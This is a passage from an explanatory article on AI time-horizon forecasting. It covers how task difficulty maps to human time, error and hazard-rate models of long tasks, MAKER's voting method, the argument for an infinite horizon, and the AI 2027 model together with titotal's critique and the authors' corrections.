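| 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

All three patterns from the first table reappear, with the number of subtasks in place of human time. With the exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 points of difficulty, so log T is linear in D. With the normal distribution, log T rises roughly with D² on long tasks. With evenly spread difficulties, D can never exceed 1, and human time rises without limit as D approaches 1. The predicted success rates are identical in all three cases, so we could not tell from any record of successes and failures which distribution is right.

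Log time is therefore a natural scale for the odds of success, just as Elo is for the odds of winning at chess. Steady progress on the log-time scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor every year, but the model does not guarantee steady progress.

The model is also a deliberate simplification, and Hilton acknowledges that an AI system can fail at a subtask that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model the system as facing the subtasks one at a time, with a different chance of success at each, though he didn't know what curve this would produce. Hilton thinks the best model would give longer tasks more subtasks and harder ones, but that METR's data are too noisy to estimate it.

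### Evidence that could fix the mapping

*BRIDGE* (2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results, then compared it with human time. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also found little curvature in this relationship, though tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty.

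These results favour the first pattern over the range that METR has tested. But the straight line depends on the logistic formula. If researchers replaced the difficulty b in *BRIDGE* with e^b, human time would be proportional to difficulty raised to the power 0.82, and steady gains in ability on the old scale would become exponential gains on the new one.

Giving each task a single difficulty may also be too simple. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec fitted a model that treats a task as a chain of necessary steps. This model accounted for different AI models doing unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, but not for a similar pattern among the tasks themselves.

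*General capability* suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and their ability. A less able person would then take a constant multiple of a more able person's time on every task. Psychologists often use models of this form, and people's completion times tend to be spread evenly around their average on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, the time horizon has grown exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, while AI ability has risen roughly linearly. But these models assume the exponential relationship, so their success shows only that it is a convenient description. Other spacings of difficulty could describe the same times.

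Researchers could avoid estimating difficulty by generating puzzles with a known structure and timing people on them, but they would still have to choose what to count. If a person solves Towers of Hanoi at a steady pace, log T is linear in the number of discs, while T is linear in the number of moves. *General capability* compares this problem to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so they gave slightly different temperature scales. Scientists settled on a better scale after a long period of improving both theory and instruments, and AI research has no comparable theory of capability.

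Whether the mapping gives difficulty a ceiling that ability can reach doesn't depend on the spacing. In Hilton's model, evenly spread subtasks give a ceiling of 1, but no system can reach it, and success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. Researchers could test for a reachable ceiling by giving one AI system tasks far longer than its horizon and checking whether its success rate keeps falling towards zero. For example, we can assume that success for a system with a four-hour horizon and ability 30 in the first table follows σ(0.04(θ − D)), which matches METR's typical slope in the first pattern.

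| Pattern | Success on 40-hour tasks | Success on 400-hour tasks | Success as length grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T linear in D | 12% | 2% | approaches 0% |
| log T proportional to D² | 32% | 22% | approaches 0% |
| T = T₀/(1 − D/D*) | 41% | 40% | levels off at 40% |

A success rate that levelled off above zero would be evidence of such a ceiling well before any system had an infinite horizon. Researchers could compare success rates without agreeing on units of difficulty. No finite set of tasks could prove that the rate stays level forever, but the patterns already differ greatly at 40 hours.

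When METR published its March 2026 analysis, its suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and human times are unreliable near the top of that range. A statistician who works with METR recalled that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

The result would also depend on which long tasks METR chose. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR can make new long tasks as easy or as hard as it likes, whereas extrapolating the current trend assumes a certain difficulty for them. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* adds that long problems are much easier to write than hard ones. If METR extended its suite mainly by making tasks longer, their difficulty could level off even if the difficulty of real long projects didn't. The horizon might then rise sharply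 because of how people had written the test.

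## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An AI system can fail a long task even if every step is easy, because it could make a mistake at any of them. If such mistakes are the main limit on AI systems, the growth of the time horizon depends on how quickly the mistakes become rarer.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, the system completes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task it can complete at a success rate of s is therefore:

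n = ln s / ln p

A system with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. With 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to 693 steps, and with 99.99% to about 6,900. When errors are rare, this 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so reducing the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles every year, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The yearly gain shrinks from 21 percentage points to four while the horizon grows exponentially.

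### Three ways errors could become rarer

The table shows the 50% horizon, in steps, for three systems that all start with an error rate of 1%. The first system's error rate halves every year. The second system's rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a year until it reaches zero. The third system's rate approaches 0.1%, with the part above 0.1% halving every year.

| Year | Error rate halves | Error rate falls in a straight line | Error rate has a floor |
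|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 138 | 86 | 126 |
| 2 | 277 | 115 | 213 |
| 3 | 554 | 173 | 326 |
| 4 | 1,109 | 346 | 443 |
| 5 | 2,218 | infinite | 541 |
| 10 | about 71,000 | infinite | 687 |

As with the mean time between failures, the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate keeps halving, and grows without bound in a finite time if the error rate falls to zero in a straight line. If the error rate has a floor, the horizon approaches a ceiling of 693 steps, though its early growth could easily be mistaken for a slightly slow exponential. For the first four years, the straight-line system has the shortest horizon of the three.

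The straight-line fall is the hardest to justify. It removes a fifth of the remaining errors in the first year, half in the fourth and all in the fifth. The last errors would have to be as easy to remove as the first, but they may be the rarest and most obscure.

### A half-life for AI agents

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore uses the minutes a person would need. His model has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of task length of making an error that the agent can't recover from. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds at a task of length t with probability:

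p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, AI agents would reach any given task length at 80% reliability about a year after they reach it at 50%, and at 99% reliability about four years after they reach it at 50%.

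Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test. The curve didn't fit the results for people, who succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

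### Comparing 80% and 50% horizons

The predicted ratio of 0.32 is easy to compare with METR's published horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged suite | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

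Ord considered the first ratio close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. The later ratios are much further from it. A constant hazard rate, applied to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value.

METR calculates both horizons in each pair from one fitted curve, so these pairs are less direct evidence than they seem. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope of the curve. Anything that flattens the curve, such as occasional failures on very easy tasks, lowers the ratio. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, making the ratio about 0.23.

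Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimated their effect by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to zero noise, a method with very wide uncertainty. It did this for four versions of the success curve, each on all tasks and on private tasks only. The eight resulting ratios for Claude Opus 4.6 range from 0.17 to 0.23, all below 0.32, so measurement problems explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

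### Hazard rates that seem to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one number to the constant-hazard model:

p = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ sets how the hazard rate changes with task length. The hazard rate stays constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

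This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts κ at about 0.6 for most AI agents, which makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon. On tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard rate. On tasks a tenth as long as that horizon, it would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%. The human κ of 0.37 gives a success rate of 22% on 12-hour tasks, close to what METR measured.

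Newer models have a larger λ but about the same κ. If that continues, horizons at all success rates will grow at the same pace, as the 50% and 80% horizons have so far. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon is 0.09, which suggests a κ of about 0.48, but its estimated κ was similar to other models'. Ord suspects the mismatch is due to noise.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter κ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven. Distinguishing the two curves at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, so Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

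### Easier tasks or safer agents

A falling hazard rate may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because they have understood the task by then. The measured rate can also fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds at 45% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, that rate would imply 20% success on eight-hour tasks. The actual figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half.

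Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to METR's curves in general. Any logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less, which includes most models' curves, could come from tasks with constant hazard rates, or equally from tasks with rising ones.

Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard rate is constant within a task. If it is, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task, since both require two hours without a fatal error. In METR's data, two successes by a leading model on a task were typically about as likely as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that hazard rates rise during a task.

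The result depends on several assumptions that might not hold, such as that two runs don't share a fault in the testing software and that a longer task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one. The evidence is clearest for five leading models on METR's original suite. On the enlarged suite, it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. But no version of the analysis shows a falling hazard rate, so Hamilton's values of κ are poor evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

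### Testing execution without difficulty

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is equally easy. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its trials. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the trials to contain a mistake. The models became less accurate as they went on, meaning that their hazard rate rose.

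To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches language models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes may be another mistake. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but their accuracy also fell when some were wrong.

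Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. A rising hazard rate therefore isn't inevitable in language models, and a new training method can remove one cause of it quite suddenly.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the corresponding error rate, assuming every step is equally likely to fail.

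| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested, all from 2025, managed no more than six steps. The single-turn test is easier than most long tasks in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while most steps in a software project depend on earlier ones. But a programmer can go back and fix a mistake, and the experiment gave no credit for that.

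### Whether randomness keeps the horizon finite

One argument against an infinite time horizon is that randomness in language models may give every minute of work at least some fixed chance of an unrecoverable error. If so, the success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon can't exceed about 0.69 divided by that chance, in minutes, however capable the system is otherwise.

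The argument is valid, but the ceiling could be very high. With one unrecoverable error per million minutes of human work, the 50% horizon would be about 11,600 hours, or almost six years of full-time work. Growth could be faster than exponential for a long time before this ceiling slowed it.

The chance of error also has to stay above a fixed minimum throughout the task. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal error in the first hour, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. These chances add up to only 20%, and the agent would finish even extremely long tasks about 81% of the time. But the horizon can remain finite even when the hazard rate falls, because the total risk can still grow without limit, as it does in Hamilton's Weibull curves for any κ above zero.

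The effect of errors also depends on how a task is scored. If a game with 1,000 levels passes only when every level works, one unrepaired bug makes the whole game fail. If only 80% of the levels have to work and each fails independently 1% of the time, making the game longer doesn't make failure more likely. Similarly, a fixed chance of failure per task, whatever the task's length, doesn't limit the 50% horizon. METR tried capping its success curve at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. The cap lowers the success rate slightly at every length but doesn't make it approach zero.

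The main reply to the argument is that systems can catch errors before they become unrecoverable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, do this by voting. Their system, MAKER, asks a language model for the same step several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the correct answer with probability:

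1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 0.99, requiring a lead of one vote is the same as asking once and gives a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Requiring a lead of two raises the horizon to about 6,800 steps, and a lead of three raises it to about 670,000. Each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the horizon by about 99.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models usually failed beyond five or six discs. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, which made about one mistake per thousand steps. Each call to the model covered one move, and the prompt contained the strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. It accepted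 a move only when that move led by three votes, and it completed every move correctly.

No fixed amount of voting reduces the error rate to zero, so a system that always requires a lead of three still has a finite horizon. But the system can require a larger lead on longer tasks. At a p of 0.99, finishing a million steps with a 95% chance of success requires a lead of four, and finishing a trillion requires a lead of seven. The number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With enough computing power, a system could therefore keep its success rate at 95% on tasks of any length, even though each answer was still partly random.

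This method works only if someone divides the task into small steps and the correct answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make the system more likely to choose it. Mistakes must also be mostly independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in both, but during the full task one step took 18 rounds of voting. Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because a short description of the position contains everything needed for the next move. In a research project, nobody knows all the steps in advance, and an early misjudgment can make every later step look correct.

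### When difficulty is the limit

METR's repeated runs suggest that something besides accumulated slips also limits models on long tasks. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task near its horizon, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. METR found that they did on about two-thirds of these tasks. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

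The running-sum experiment supports the same conclusion. At a rate of one slip per 9,800 steps, GPT-5 would reach a 50% chance of failure after about 6,800 steps. For slips alone to explain a 50% failure rate at its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a task of that length would have to contain a step for every 1.2 seconds of human work. The comparison is rough because steps in software work are harder than adding two numbers, but simple slips probably don't explain most of GPT-5's failures on those tasks.

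If difficulty is the limit, greater reliability helps much less. For example, an agent might have the necessary skills for 60% of tasks at every length, and slip often enough on those tasks to have a half-life of ten hours. Its 50% horizon would be 2.6 hours. Halving the rate of slips would double this to 5.3 hours, while having the skills for 90% of tasks, with the original rate of slips, would raise it to 8.5 hours. If the agent had the skills for less than 50% of tasks, it would have no 50% horizon, however rarely it slipped.

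Without slips, the original agent would succeed on 60% of tasks of any length. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, but it would never reach 80%. In reality, the share of tasks within an agent's abilities probably falls as tasks get longer, and the growth of the horizon then depends on how difficulty rises with human time. A fixed error rate per minute puts a ceiling on the horizon, but difficulty doesn't, because a system with the right skills could succeed at long tasks as well as short ones. Its horizon could rise very quickly until slips became the main limit again.

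METR's current data can't fully separate these two limits. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and inserting errors. If agents can do every part separately but fail when the parts are joined, accumulated errors are the more likely cause. If they always fail at the same part, they probably lack a skill the task requires.

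## The argument for an infinite horizon and the models built on it

If an AI system had every skill that people use on long projects and could correct its own mistakes, no task would be too long for it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that such a system would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have used this idea in forecasts of when AI will take over programming at AI companies. The best-known forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, meaning it is much better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

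### From matching people to an infinite horizon

METR made the argument first, in the paper that introduced the time horizon. If an AI system can do everything that expert humans can do with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite, because it meets that rate on tasks of any length. An exponentially growing horizon is finite at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially to get there.

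The argument depends on measuring difficulty relative to humans. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland notes that an infinite horizon sounds strange to people who think of difficulty as intrinsic, since some problems would surely defeat even a very capable AI. On a human-relative scale, the AI only has to complete tasks that humans can complete. By contrast, the group expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly if computing power and training methods keep improving at a steady pace, and eventually to stop rising at the limits of intelligence.

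Lifland adds two conditions to METR's definition of the horizon. The AI must finish a task as quickly as a typical programmer who does similar work at a leading AI company. It may also use only a fair share of computing power, so if 1% of the company's programmers would normally work on the task, the AI gets 1% of the computing power set aside for automated programming. The AI therefore gets more time and computing power for tasks that take people longer.

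Under these conditions, the success rate of an AI that plans and corrects itself better than people do could rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% on extremely long tasks. The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the last. Lifland considers an infinite horizon much more likely than a finite one.

He tests this by imagining human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for one attempt at a task, they could make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the programmers can recognise a success, at least one attempt succeeds with probability:

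1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. Programmers working a million times faster would need a p of only 0.00016%.

But the horizon is infinite only if p stays above this minimum at every task length. People's success rates in METR's data fall as tasks get longer, and if they kept falling towards zero, they would eventually drop below any fixed minimum. The attempts also have to be independent, but a programmer who misunderstands a problem may repeat the same mistake in all 100 attempts.

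### Reliability on million-year tasks

The original *AI 2027* forecast was more cautious about this argument, noting that METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. In a 2025 online discussion, a reader asked whether the authors thought this defeated the argument.

Lifland tentatively answered that it didn't, because the main obstacle to an infinite horizon was faulty tasks. Longer tasks are more likely to contain an ambiguity or a bug that makes them impossible to complete reliably. If a quarter of very long tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed on only 75% of them, and its 80% horizon would be finite. Lifland guessed that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon on a fault-free version of METR's suite. A METR researcher added that METR had used a success curve running from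 0 to 100% only because it fitted the data well. If some tasks turned out to be inherently unreliable, METR could fit a different curve.

Jacob Hilton, who proposed the hardest-subtask model of task length, argued that even with a faultless test suite, an infinite horizon assumes perfect reliability, while almost any complex system has some small chance of error. Suppose an AI succeeds at 99% of one-million-year tasks. A ten-million-year task should be at least as hard as ten one-million-year tasks in a row, which the AI would complete about 90% of the time if its failures were independent. By the same reasoning, its success rate on a 69-million-year task would be at most about 50%.

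Lifland called this his main reason to doubt a finite-time blow-up. But it implies that even an AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only once in ten million attempts at tasks of some length (about 1.6 billion years in Hilton's example), which he found hard to believe. He also thought a speed requirement might change the result. If researchers defined task length by how long AI systems take and gave people the same time limits, people might do better on longer tasks, because their advantage is in long projects rather than speed.

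An AI could also check its work by voting, as MAKER did, but the number of votes per step has to rise with task length, though only slowly. Lifland's fair-share rule gives roughly the same computing power per step on long and short tasks, so voting alone could not support tasks of unlimited length. Even so, at 99% accuracy per step, a system with enough computing power to raise the required lead by ten votes would have a horizon about 10^20 times longer. Hilton may therefore be right that the horizon can never be infinite, but this matters little for forecasts unless the AI makes errors that further checking can't find.

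### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Critics also call the argument circular. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and exponential growth can't produce one, growth might become faster than exponential, or the current way of building AI might not lead to superintelligence. The argument favours the first possibility only for someone who already expects superintelligence to arrive.

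Lifland also expects it because people probably aren't close to the limits of programming ability. This makes better programmers possible but doesn't show that current methods will produce them. In a footnote, he outlines another approach: forecast the arrival of superintelligence without using time horizons, then check whether an exponential trend would reach a long enough horizon by that date.

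For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies from about $20 billion a year, multiplying it by 4.1 each year. Revenue then reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in late 2025. If that horizon doubled every 5.5 months, it would be about two working years by the end of 2031, and if it doubled every four months, about 59 years. Someone who believes the revenue forecast and thinks two years is far too short for an AI that earns that much has a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster, but that reason is much weaker if the horizon would reach 59 years.

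A finite horizon may be enough for superintelligence too. An AI that can complete thousand-year projects but fails at billion-year ones would still surpass people at everything they do. Exponential growth eventually reaches any finite horizon, although it might take longer than other evidence suggests. Lifland thinks a very large finite horizon would probably still point towards faster-than-exponential growth, for the reason in his footnote.

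titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objects to infinity itself. A task with an infinite horizon, according to titotal, would be one that a person could complete only with infinite time, and people could achieve a great deal in any very long finite time. But an infinite horizon only requires success at tasks of every finite length.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show when growth would speed up. The horizon could keep growing exponentially for years and then become infinite within months of a technical breakthrough. Lifland thinks this is possible but expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier. Kokotajlo points out that forecasters who expect a jump should still be uncertain about its date, so the probability that it has happened should rise fairly smoothly over time. This justifies a smooth forecast, but the horizon could still follow a straight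 line on METR's chart until the jump.

### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

Lifland also gives a reason to expect acceleration before the horizon becomes extremely long. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require many new skills, while going from one-year to ten-year tasks may mostly require reusing the same skills. If so, each doubling of the horizon should take less effort than the last.

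He divides skills into two groups. Specialised knowledge, such as how to use a particular programming library, mainly determines success on short tasks. The second group, which he calls long-horizon agency, includes making and revising plans, recognising promising directions, dividing a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Someone working on a long project repeatedly divides the work, attempts one part, moves on if it succeeds, and tries again or changes the plan if it fails.

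Doubling the horizon from one minute to two therefore depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on long-horizon agency. Lifland expects agency skills to transfer better, because planning is more similar across projects than knowledge is across fields. An improvement in planning could then help with many long tasks.

The argument about skills doesn't require human-level AI to arrive, unlike the infinite-horizon argument. It also doesn't imply that the horizon becomes infinite in finite time, because doubling times can keep shrinking without their sum being finite. Kokotajlo still justified a superexponential trend with the infinite-horizon argument in December 2025, but he later relied more on the argument about skills.

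The *AI 2027* forecast put rough numbers on this idea, suggesting that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step contains about six doublings, so this is consistent with every doubling being 10% easier than the last (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). But the numbers were judgements, and titotal argued that the forecasters should have looked for a way to measure them.

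titotal also doubts that longer tasks need fewer new skills. An amateur may be able to finish a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The later doublings could therefore be harder for AI systems even if they were easier for people.

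Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, which suggests that people who do well on short tasks also tend to do well on long ones. AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks resemble work trials more than an ordinary day at work, because they come with clear instructions and an automatic score. By the time an AI can reliably do a week of real work, its measured horizon might be several months. If acceleration starts when AI systems can do one week of real work after another, it would appear at a longer measured horizon than the argument suggests.

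The argument may fit AI companies better than most workplaces. If few of their projects last more than a year, an AI that can do several weeks of real work could soon handle most of them. But current models may lack the kind of intelligence that long projects need. One reader of the group's response, who works on AI safety, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence will require at least one further breakthrough. If so, it could take a long time for agency skills to improve enough to make later doublings easier.

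### The AI 2027 model

The *AI 2027* model forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 10% to subexponential growth, and most of the rest to exponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

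titotal turned this rule into an equation. With H₀ as the starting horizon, T₀ as the first doubling time and α as the reduction per doubling, n doublings take:

t = T₀(1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

Solving for n and multiplying H₀ by 2^n gives:

H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With the model's values, this is 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.58, with t in months. The growth is hyperbolic, and the value reaches infinity after 45 months. For dates in 2030, the formula gives complex numbers, which have no meaning as task lengths.

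The model counted an AI as a superhuman coder only once the AI reached a certain 80% horizon. Nikola Jurkovic, another of the forecasters, set this threshold at 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at ten years. The table shows how many months it would take to reach each threshold from the 15-minute starting horizon.

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
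|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | never | 45 |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months to the forecast under exponential growth, but only eight under the superexponential rule. The rule therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to how good an AI has to be, but much more sensitive to α, which the original model fixed at 10% without any uncertainty. If α were 5%, the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite.

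These figures count months of progress at the 2024 pace. The full model then shortened them to reflect AI systems speeding up AI research, so even in its exponential case the horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. It also added time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.

### titotal's critique and the authors' response

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published the critique in June 2025. One of its main points is that the blow-up comes at T₀/α, which contains neither the starting horizon nor the required one. With the same first doubling time, the horizon could start at a nanosecond and still become infinite after 45 months. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035, because the simulation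 also included slower kinds of growth.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems are, not on the date. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first would take about 16 years. The horizon would take about 159 years to reach 15 minutes and another 45 months to become infinite.

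This answers the nanosecond example but not the more realistic case where METR's human times are all too long by the same factor. Correcting them would leave the doubling time, and so the date of the blow-up, unchanged. That is reasonable, since correcting the units shouldn't change when AI systems can do tasks of every length. The weakness is the reliance on T₀ and α, because small changes in either can move the date by years.

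titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 with its central estimates. The superexponential curve missed METR's earlier data badly, while the exponential one came closer. Part of the problem was how the model calculated the boost from AI-assisted research. It set this multiplier at 1.1 for 2025, but going back to 2022 gave about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3 to 30% faster.

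The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant the model to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between today's multiplier of 1.1 and a superhuman coder's 8.5, the code gave 3.06, while the intended method gives 1.87. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better and the exponential one matched it worse. The group admitted the good match was largely luck, since they hadn't checked the model against past data before publication.

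Even a good match to the past data wouldn't have settled the question. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost identical over the past, but one reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence that the horizon would become infinite, and they relied mainly on the conceptual arguments.

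They also gave up one of their original arguments, that growth was superexponential because AI companies had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal showed that a shorter delay points towards slower growth. If one model was released seven months after it was finished and a later model one month after, the two were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest.

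Another dispute concerned a widely shared chart in which each doubling of the horizon was supposedly 15% easier than the last. The curve didn't come from the model, and the authors later found that their code had applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon. They apologised for both mistakes, but noted that the model's central forecast had shown slower growth in 2025 than the chart did. New AI results would therefore have looked even more impressive compared with the model's forecast.

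Fixing the bug that titotal found delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors still concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight.

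### The doubling-difficulty factor in the later model

In December 2025, the group replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures model. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The model links the time horizon to effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI using the methods of a fixed reference date. If a company finds a training method twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles even with the same hardware.

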